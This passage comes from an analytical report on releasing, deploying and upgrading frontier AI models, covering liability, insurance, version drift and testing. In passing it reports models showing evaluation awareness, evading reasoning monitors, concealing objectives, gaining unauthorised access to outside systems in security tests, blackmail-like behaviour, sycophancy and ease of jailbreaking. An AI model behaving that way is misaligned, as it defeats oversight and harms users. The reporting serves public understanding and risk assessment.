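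The reassuring part of that comparison is less certain because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

The outside results in the card are also mixed, and OpenAI had to weigh them with its own to reach a single decision. In OpenAI's biology tests, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the less demanding tasks. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found both gains and losses. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier, but the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

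OpenAI had to decide not only whether to release the models but also what they would refuse and who could use them. It found that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. It plans to offer a version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only to a small group it has approved separately. The precautions also inconvenience ordinary users. Geekweek reports that the version for everyday conversations refused legitimate requests slightly more often in tests with difficult prompts.

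### What Anthropic committed to in November 2026

A developer can also decide to pause training before there is a model to release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

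Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes parts of the essay. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no particular incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

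Anthropic is using the time to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and plans to move over 100 more employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work.

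Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic has also paused model releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, states that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the pause will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. But neither the Associated Press report nor Amodei's post announcing the essay, which Freedom Bunker reproduces, mentions a pause on releases. The post confirms only the delay in pretraining. A pause on general releases would also still allow limited ones, such as the Claude Mythos preview in the spring. So a bank that uses Claude should not assume that its model will stay the same until the new year.

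Even the confirmed delay depends mostly on Anthropic's own judgement. The company decides what counts as enough progress by January, and these reports do not describe the condition for starting again as a test result that outsiders could check.

Much of the essay is about what Amodei wants from Congress, as distinct from what Anthropic already does. He proposes risk assessments before training, internal use and release, and mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations. Regulators could block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Evaluators would work inside AI companies with about the same access as employees. Anthropic has already tried something like this by letting METR examine internal data and interview staff. He also wants the 14-day wait to become 60 to 90 days by law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei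 has no plan for controlling the regulators, and that large developers would write rules that keep smaller ones out.

A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement that, according to UA.News, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Like Amodei's ideas for legislation, this is a proposal, and customers cannot tell from it when OpenAI will release or withhold its next model.

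### Releasing early or waiting

The GPT-4o episode supports an argument for releasing a model early to a limited group. OpenAI's launch process missed the sycophancy, but two days of public use revealed it. OpenAI argues that tests will never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone. People also keep finding new uses for a model. When OpenAI reviewed the failure, it noted that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. Testers would have found it hard to write realistic questions for this use before it became common.

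A limited release would expose fewer people to such faults. If OpenAI had given the GPT-4o update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users, the flattery would have reached 5 million people, which is more than enough to notice a common fault. But OpenAI had already tried the model on a small number of users and learned mainly that they liked it. A larger trial would have helped only if OpenAI had measured something else or read what the users wrote. Trial users also have to resemble the people who will use the model later. A company that uses an early version of Astra to make spreadsheets will not discover how it responds to someone who has just divorced.

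The case for withholding a model is strongest when a developer already knows about a serious fault and cannot undo its effects. OpenAI stopped GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the old version, but restoring an old version of an agent does not recover the files it has deleted, and a user who received a misleading report may not know that any are missing. OpenAI would also have learned less from a limited release of GPT-6.1 because it had already found the faults during its own testing.

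The same reasoning can be written as a rule. If q is the probability that a warning is right, H the harm that the fault would do after release and D the cost of waiting, the developer should wait when

qH > D.

Nobody can reliably estimate all three, but the rule shows why the 2025 decision was a mistake even given what OpenAI knew then. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so users would have lost little by waiting another two weeks. Because D was so small, even a one-in-five chance that the testers were right was reason enough to investigate. For GPT-6.1, D was much larger, because it was a flagship model and competitors were close behind, but q was near 1.

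Competition raises D and can also reduce the benefit of waiting. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had finished training its first Claude but chose to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision had been right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

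In his new essay, Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that waits gives up much of its lead, and the public may soon get a similar model from someone else anyway. That is a reason to prefer rules that apply to every developer, as Amodei does. It is a weaker reason to release a model with a known fault, since a competitor's model may not have that fault.

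## Why companies hold back from public-facing systems or go ahead

After a developer releases a model, each deployer decides whether to put it in front of the public. A bank saves money whenever its assistant answers a question in place of a clerk, and loses money when the assistant misleads or insults a customer. The bank can easily estimate the savings, which are small and regular, but it can't foresee the few answers that determine its losses.

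### What a company can afford

Suppose a company expects two million conversations a year, saves one dollar on each, and expects 10 damaging answers (invented figures). The service breaks even if the average damaging answer costs

(2,000,000 × $1)/10 = $200,000.

The least certain number here is the 10 damaging answers a year. If the model gives only 2, the company can afford $1 million for each, but if it gives 50, the company can afford only $40,000 for each. The table shows the yearly profit at three different costs.

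| Average cost of a damaging answer | Profit with 2 a year | Profit with 10 | Profit with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1.96 million | $1.8 million | $1 million |
| $100,000 | $1.8 million | $1 million | −$3 million |
| $1.5 million | −$1 million | −$13 million | −$73 million |

Uncertainty about the count affects the decision only if the cost is between $40,000 and $1 million. Whichever count is right, the service makes money at a cost of $20,000 and loses money at $1.5 million.

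In that range, a company should pay to learn more before it launches. Suppose the model has a five-in-six chance of giving 2 damaging answers a year and a one-in-six chance of giving 50, for an average of 10. At $100,000 per damaging answer, the expected profit is $1 million, so launching is better than holding back. But the company also has a one-in-six chance of losing $3 million, so knowing the true count beforehand would be worth up to $500,000. Fifty damaging answers in two million conversations is a rate of one in 40,000. By the rule of three, 120,000 representative test conversations without a damaging answer would make a rate that high unlikely. At ten cents each, those tests would cost $12,000.

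A company that could not survive a $3 million loss might still decide against a public-facing system, even though the average result is good. It also needs to know how much a damaging answer would cost, and the best-known legal case over a chatbot's answer ended in a very small award.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel.

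Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction on November 17. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. But the airline did not refund the difference, so Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that the correct policy was on its website, and relied on contract terms that it did not submit as evidence. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected all three arguments. He wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was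 part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it made an untrue or misleading statement, that it did so negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of these. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees, for a total of 812.02. (The award seems to be 20 dollars too low, because Rivers made two ten-dollar slips in his sums, one in the total that Moffatt had paid and one in the reduced price of the outbound flight.)

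Even 50 awards of this size would cost about 40,600 Canadian dollars, a small fraction of the two million US dollars saved in the example. Staff time and publicity would add to the total, but a wrong answer about a fare is unlikely to cost close to $40,000.

The case is also weaker evidence about generative AI than its fame suggests. Rivers noted that Air Canada had not explained what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place some weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so the answer may have come from a fixed script. If so, someone at the airline had written or approved the error. A new language model may produce an error that nobody wrote, even after its deployer has tested it on 100,000 conversations. Rivers did not have to say how much testing amounts to reasonable care, so the case leaves open whether that deployer would be negligent.

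Lawyers have given the decision modest weight. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), a legal commentary, treats it as a small step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on private law, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

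### Liability in 2026

Moffatt does not bind American courts, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The decision still mattered, partly because the tribunal needed little new law to reach its result, so other courts could reach the same result by applying their own ordinary rules.

A company may also argue that its chatbot had no authority to waive a fee or change a contract. According to Mondaq, this can settle whether the contract changed, but the customer may still have a claim for having been misled. That claim depends largely on whether it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. Few people would rely heavily on a public page that gives opening hours, but a customer has good reason to believe a bank's assistant that greets her by name inside her account and gives her a payment deadline. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes counts for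 less in that setting, especially if the bank has made it hard to reach a person.

Defamation differs because the injured person is usually someone outside the conversation. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company because the journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT warned users about errors, and Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor damage. A deployer cannot count on the same defence. If a bank's assistant falsely tells a customer that a local builder is under investigation for fraud, she may well believe it and cancel her contract with him. The builder could then show a loss.

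Liability is least settled for agents that act on a user's behalf. Anthropic discussed this in the prospectus for its planned share sale, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which draws on a Reuters report. The company considers it unclear whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, and when those actions bind the organisation that deployed it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves and suggests that responsibility lies with the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should answer for a result nobody foresaw, a question that unpredictable models are likely to raise often.

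Deployers also need to know how much they can recover from the developer. Anthropic's terms limit its liability, though the company concedes that the limits may not be "enforceable or adequate". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that Anthropic expects that it could face claims even from customers who configured, deployed or supervised the agent themselves. But if the limits hold, a bank that rents the model may owe its customers far more than it can recover from Anthropic.

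### Duties that a conversation can trigger

A company can break the law through its chatbot even if the chatbot says nothing false. Suppose a bank customer types "That transfer was not mine", and the chatbot replies with sympathy and instructions for changing a password. Under Regulation E, a US rule, a bank must follow a set procedure once it receives a valid notice of an error in an electronic transfer, and the notice can be oral. According to Mondaq, whether a message to a chatbot counts as notice depends on its content, the channel and what the bank has told its customers. If it counts, the bank has to act even if nobody there has read the message.

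Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which generally requires the customer to send written notice to a particular address within 60 days of the first statement containing the error. A message to the chatbot may not count as that notice, so an assistant that says "I've opened a dispute for you" could cause the customer to miss the deadline.

A new model version can affect both procedures. Suppose the old model forwarded every message containing a dispute to the disputes team, and the new one forwards 98%. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dispute, a bank with 50,000 conversations a day would fail to forward about one dispute a day. A test for false statements would not detect this. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau identified this problem in 2023, along with inaccurate answers and poor access to staff, though its paper created no new obligations.

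Some newer laws deal with chatbots directly. *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues* (2026), an article by the American law firm Jones Walker, describes one that Washington State's governor signed in March 2026. It lets individuals sue over breaches of transparency and safety requirements, and it targets manipulative techniques such as imitating a romance with a minor. California, New York and several other states have passed similar measures. Legislators probably did not write these laws with a bank's fee assistant in mind, but a right for individuals to sue can raise the cost of a fault that affects many people slightly.

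Jones Walker also expects the FTC to look at chatbots that mislead users or hide their limitations. The firm advises companies not to assume that a vendor has assessed the risks of their particular service. The main immediate effect of regulation is therefore that a deployer has to do its own testing and be able to show that someone is monitoring the service. This work costs money even if the model never gives a damaging answer, which reduces the dollar saved on each conversation.

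### Why insurers are wary

A company that cannot tell whether its AI system will give 2 damaging answers or 50 would like to pay an insurer a fixed premium to take on that risk. Insurers can usually do this because they cover many customers whose accidents are mostly unrelated.

Frontier models make insurance harder to provide, since thousands of deployers may rent the same one. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The insurer expects 10 claims a year, and if they are independent, more than 20 would be very rare, so it can set its premiums accordingly. But if the claims all depend on whether one new model has a certain fault, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is still 10, but the insurer would need $1 billion to pay all 1,000 claims.

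Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which usually includes defamation.

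These exclusions would not have changed much for Air Canada, because general liability insurance does not usually cover a customer's purely financial loss, such as an overpaid fare. A company needs other insurance for that. The exclusions would matter more for a claim like the defamed builder's, which a bank could once have passed to its insurer but might now have to pay itself. The bank might not notice the change until it renewed its policy.

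Developers have a similar problem on a larger scale. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is about disasters, so it does not show that an ordinary customer service bot is uninsurable.

### Customers who do not come back

For most deployers, the most common loss is probably a customer who gives up on the assistant without saying so. In a 2026 study by the research company Gartner, only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. *Špatná zkušenost s AI chatbotem*, Louda's report on the Czech site Computertrends, quotes the Gartner analyst Eric Keller, who compares the result to a leaky bucket. One failure can put a customer off for good, even if the chatbot later improves.

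If the other 73% really stay away, small differences in reliability add up. When a chatbot fails in a share f of contacts, the share of customers still willing to use it after k contacts is

(1 − 0.73f)^k.

At a 5% failure rate, about 36% of customers have given up after 12 contacts, compared with about 8% at a 1% failure rate. A new version that fails more often for a few weeks could therefore drive away customers who would not return after the bank fixed it.

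But Gartner's own results suggest that people may not do what they say. Half of customers said they would use a chatbot if a company offered one, yet only 7% had done so in their last contact with customer service. Customers who say they will never return might still do so if the alternative is a 40-minute phone queue.

The study is also mostly about poor service rather than surprising output. Louda's examples of bad experiences include a chatbot that misunderstands the problem, gives only general information or makes it harder to reach a person. Customers leave chatbots that are unhelpful even when their behavior is predictable. Nearly 90% of customers consider access to a human essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service.

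An outrageous answer can also damage a company's reputation among people who have never used the service. A single screenshot can do this even if the customer involved lost nothing. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that manipulative behaviour by a model could hurt its reputation "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm", as quoted in NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

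Holding back does not fully protect a company from AI errors. Gartner found that customers were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside generative AI tool as to the company's own chatbot. A bank with no assistant still has customers who ask ChatGPT about its fees and complain to the bank when the answer is wrong. The bank is less likely to be liable for that answer, but it cannot correct it.

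### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before first selling shares to the public. The section on risks takes up 93 of its 335 pages. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length alone proves little, since the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker, had 50,400.

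The press mostly reported the warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is of almost no use to a bank deciding whether to use Claude in its customer chat, and the passages on biological weapons, authoritarian surveillance and local opposition to data centres are of little use either. These general warnings about AI would apply even if a model's everyday answers were entirely predictable.

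Other passages do concern unpredictable output. NDTV reports that Anthropic acknowledges it may not fully understand why its models sometimes behave as they do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This matters to deployers because they rely on the developer's tests for everything they cannot test themselves.

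Anthropic also warns that its models' abilities may grow faster than it can develop safety measures, and that agents could delete data or complete payments before anyone can intervene. The risk from agents is the most relevant one in the document for a bank that lets its assistant act on accounts.

A company's warning to investors that something "could" happen is weak evidence that its management expects it, because the list of risks is partly legal self-protection. American law requires companies to disclose their risks (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted by CBS News, notes that long lists are common. A company that leaves out a risk may be sued if the risk materialises, while adding another paragraph takes little effort.

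Companies also have a reason not to sound too alarming. The State of AI, an online publication, points out that talking about danger had long helped Anthropic stand out as the careful developer, but that in a prospectus its managers are legally answerable to potential investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. He also describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate.

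Statements about the past are better evidence because they can be checked and a company gains little by inventing them. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as admitting that people "have been" able to get around its safeguards and may do so again. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Press accounts conflict on whether its models have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Mills and NDTV report that Anthropic says they have, while IBTimes UK describes blackmail as a concern about future models only.

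Deployers that file annual reports have the same incentives. If a bank writes that its AI tools "may produce inaccurate results", its lawyers may have copied a sentence that other banks use. A count of incidents, the amount paid in refunds or the name of a cancelled project would be far better evidence that unpredictable output had affected the bank's plans.

### Does unpredictability keep companies away?

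Judging by sales, unpredictability does not keep many companies from using AI altogether. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and, according to Mills, can reduce their use relatively quickly. They kept buying during the summer when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

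Mowshowitz considered 45% disappointing and looked for reasons. He mentions customers' dislike of several recent Claude models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from one model, and possibly the season. He does not mention fear of unexpected answers, though that could have been part of the dislike.

Revenue is a rough measure of public-facing deployment. It combines sales of chatbots for a bank's customers with sales of coding tools that only the bank's programmers use, and a company could buy many internal tools because it considers public-facing ones too risky. Revenue also depends heavily on a few customers. Anthropic's five largest provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

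Some companies say they have profited from public-facing systems. Macy's, the American department store chain, disclosed that shoppers who used its Gemini-based assistant spent 400% more than others, according to a Bloomberg report that Jones Walker cites. But the shoppers chose whether to use the assistant, and someone who asks it which winter coat comes in a size 14 is probably about to buy a coat anyway. To measure the assistant's effect, Macy's would have to offer it to a random half of its visitors and compare the two groups.

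In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and would add an estimated $40 million to that year's profit. If that pace held for a year, the gain would be about $1.45 per conversation, close to the hypothetical $1 used earlier. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of its customer service. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people for customer service again. His complaint was about ordinary quality, which a company can measure in a week, and had little to do with rare surprises.

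*People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) cites a report by the survey company Qualtrics, which found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, about four times the rate for AI use in general. Small blames companies that measure success by how many customers they keep away from staff. So weak demand and poor service are enough to explain many failed chatbots, and a company that abandons one for these reasons may still tell the press that the technology was too unpredictable.

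Companies that never launch a chatbot rarely announce that decision or explain it. The public record therefore consists mostly of launches and embarrassing failures, and nobody can use it to count the projects stopped before launch, for example by a bank's lawyers. It may understate how much unpredictability deters companies, particularly in fields such as medicine and law, where one wrong answer could cost more than a chatbot saves in a year.

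Withdrawals are easier to study. In January 2024 a customer of the parcel company DPD got its British chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD attributed the unexpected output to an error after a system update the day before, and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. It did not cite cost or weak demand. xAI disabled Grok's replies on X after the retired instructions came back, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Each company blamed a recent change to a running service, and reversed the change or switched off the faulty part without abandoning chatbots.

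## Replacing the model beneath a live service

A company can switch back to an old model only while that model is still available, and if the company rents the model, the developer decides how long that is. Developers retire old models, in Anthropic's case to free capacity for new ones. A company can keep an open-weight model for as long as it likes, but then it has to run the model itself.

### Names and notice periods

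A deployer's software sends the name of a model with every request. A fixed name, which often ends in a date, refers to one version, while a moving name refers to whichever version the developer currently assigns to it. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes moving names for Gemini that always point to the latest stable model. A bank that uses one can get a new model without changing its software. A fixed name prevents this until the developer retires that version.

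OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models and three months for specialised ones, such as its chat variants. Previews may get only two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. On June 11, 2026, it announced that the dated version of GPT-5 from August 2025 would shut down on December 11, along with the undated name "gpt-5". A deployer that adopted the dated version immediately could use it for 16 months. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down in three months. Its list of retirements includes no reason for the shorter notice.

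Anthropic promises customers 60 days' notice before it retires a model. According to its *Model deprecations*, it told customers on November 23, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later. After that date, requests to the model fail, whether they use its dated or undated name. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which for Opus 5.5 is a year after its release. Deployers that rent a model through another company may have different dates. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, normally gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust this for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

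The format of a request can also change. The newest version of Anthropic's programming interface rejects any request that sets the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is. If the bank's software still sends that setting, the new interface returns an error and the customer gets no answer.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name does not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of the bias it measured halved within seven weeks under the same recorded model name. A related component stayed the same to three decimal places, so a general measurement error is unlikely. The researchers could not identify the cause. In the same project, Claude models gave the same answers in 97.5% to 98.8% of cases when asked again two to four weeks later, so not every model drifts like this.

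### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that a product can change while keeping the same name. It compares how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Tells prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
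| Answers opinion questions | 98% | 22% |
| Writes code that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers questions through a search program | 1% | 38% |

Much of this change was in format. The June version put quotation marks around its code, probably so that it would display neatly, and the testing program could not run it. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June code was better than the March code. In the search task, the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding program could not read.

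*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper's first version, argued that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version had counted code inside quotation marks as a failure without checking the code itself, and had tested the models only on prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could really tell the two apart.

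Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own and still measured a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. The difference between the two sets of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics had left out every number with a factor below 30, which excludes about 95% of the composites in that range. A model that spots easy factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on the Chen team's set and badly on the critics'.

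The critics were right that the paper did not show GPT-4 becoming less able. But they also pointed out that a change in behaviour can break a product just as a loss of ability can. If a bank's software expects only an amount and the new model writes "The fee is €4.50", the payment form may stay empty even though the answer is correct.

Customers would notice the fall in answers to opinion questions. The June version often replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question, but 27% of its opinions changed between versions. Running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

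### What later comparisons found

Newer models differ between versions at least as much. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Given the same papers and prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82% of the papers on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, scored only 12% there. The figure for human reviewers was 31%. The main sample had only 24 papers, but on 183 others drawn at random, the share still fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions.

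Rewording the prompt did not close the gap. When Guo told both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%. The two versions still ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on a further sample. A bank might have its model rate each customer's anger from 1 to 4 and pass everyone rated 3 or above to a clerk. A new version might rank the customers in much the same order but send almost nobody to the clerk, so the bank would have to reset the threshold.

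An upgrade can also improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive models to grade how well a passage answered a search query. The share of grades that matched human ones fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 Mini with a simple prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a more structured one.

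A new model can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases the old one handled correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older model had got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) study such losses, which researchers call negative flips, in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Suppose a credit union's assistant handles 500 conversations a day, and a new model raises its accuracy from 95% to 96% by fixing 4% of the answers and spoiling 3%. Each day, 20 customers would get a better answer than before and 15 would get a worse one. Those 15 may include people who have asked the same question every month and always got the right reply.

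When a model name always points to the provider's latest version, the model's behaviour can change without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI offered so that others could study the model in ChatGPT. In both tests, the model talked with a simulated user who had conspiracy theories or delusions. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of the delusion, as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, another model graded the replies, and a different team had run the August test. But GPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, which suggests that differences in procedure were not the main cause of the change.

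### Why an old prompt gets new answers

Deployers write a system prompt by trial and error and stop when the current model does what they want. The finished prompt therefore depends on how that model fills in what the instructions leave out. *Prompt Migration* (2025), a paper about a company search product, quotes OpenAI's warning that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely than earlier models and that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred".

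The bank's prompt, for example, limits the assistant to accounts, cards and loans and rules out investment advice. The old model may have answered questions about opening hours but refused to compare two savings bonds, treating the comparison as investment advice. A more literal model could do the opposite, and both would be following the prompt.

A more capable model may also detect more. When Guo had the two versions' reviews rewritten in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked these weaknesses against the papers' text and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so the newer version was finding more real problems. Under the bank's instruction to hand over complaints, a version that identifies more remarks as complaints would likewise pass more customers to the clerks. If the old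 version had been missing half the complaints, the bank might not have enough clerks to handle those the new version passes on.

Many services use several prompts to answer one question. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, gives the example of a service that uses separate prompts to check a message for safety, classify it, rewrite it as a search, write an answer and format it. Small failure rates add up, as in the 20-step job. If five prompts each work 99% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 95% of the time. The guide recommends treating a change of model as a full release of the product.

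### From test cases to live customers

The credit union can find problems most easily at the start of an upgrade, before any customer is involved. It first runs its own test cases, a few hundred questions with known good answers, on both the old and new versions. This reveals broken formats, rejected settings, misread instructions and known faults that have become common, but not abilities that nobody thought to test.

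Before comparing the versions, staff should run the old one twice. Two runs of an unchanged model also differ, so Jerry Kaplan recommends this "null test" in the Stanford study *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If two runs of the old version differ in 5% of cases, a 6% difference between the old and new versions means little.

The tests also have to use the service's own settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. He induced these changes deliberately in small models, so his results can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary upgrade has this effect. But a deployer that reduces reasoning to save money should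 not rely on tests run at a higher reasoning setting.

Next, the credit union replays past conversations from customers who agreed to this use, and counts the faults in both versions' replies. This step is the most likely to show that a known fault has become more frequent, and reading a sample of the replies may reveal an unfamiliar habit or opinion. OpenAI similarly advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching.

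Then the credit union runs the new model alongside the old one. The software sends each live message to both, shows the customer only the old model's reply, and stores the new model's. Unlike a replay, this uses today's questions and price list, and it shows whether the new model is fast enough on a busy Monday. As with a replay, the credit union has to keep the new model from acting on customers' accounts, and it cannot see how customers would have reacted to the new replies, because their next messages respond to the old model.

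Only a release to a small share of customers can show how their behavior will change with the new model. People may write longer messages to a model that understands them better, ask it for things they never asked before, or give up on it because its tone annoys them. Someone is also likely to discover an unexpected ability of the model at this stage, such as finding security holes in a web shop. The software should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that nobody switches back and forth between versions.

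While the two versions run side by side, staff compare their faults, handoffs to clerks and repeat contacts. They should write down beforehand what results would make them expand the release or return to the old version. If they run a significance test every evening and stop at the first alarming result, they will reject many good upgrades by chance. Some faults, such as a single transfer of money to a stranger's account, are serious enough that staff should return to the old version without waiting for a statistical test.

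### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 0.1% of conversations, and the credit union wants to know if the new one makes it in 0.2%. With n conversations for each version, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

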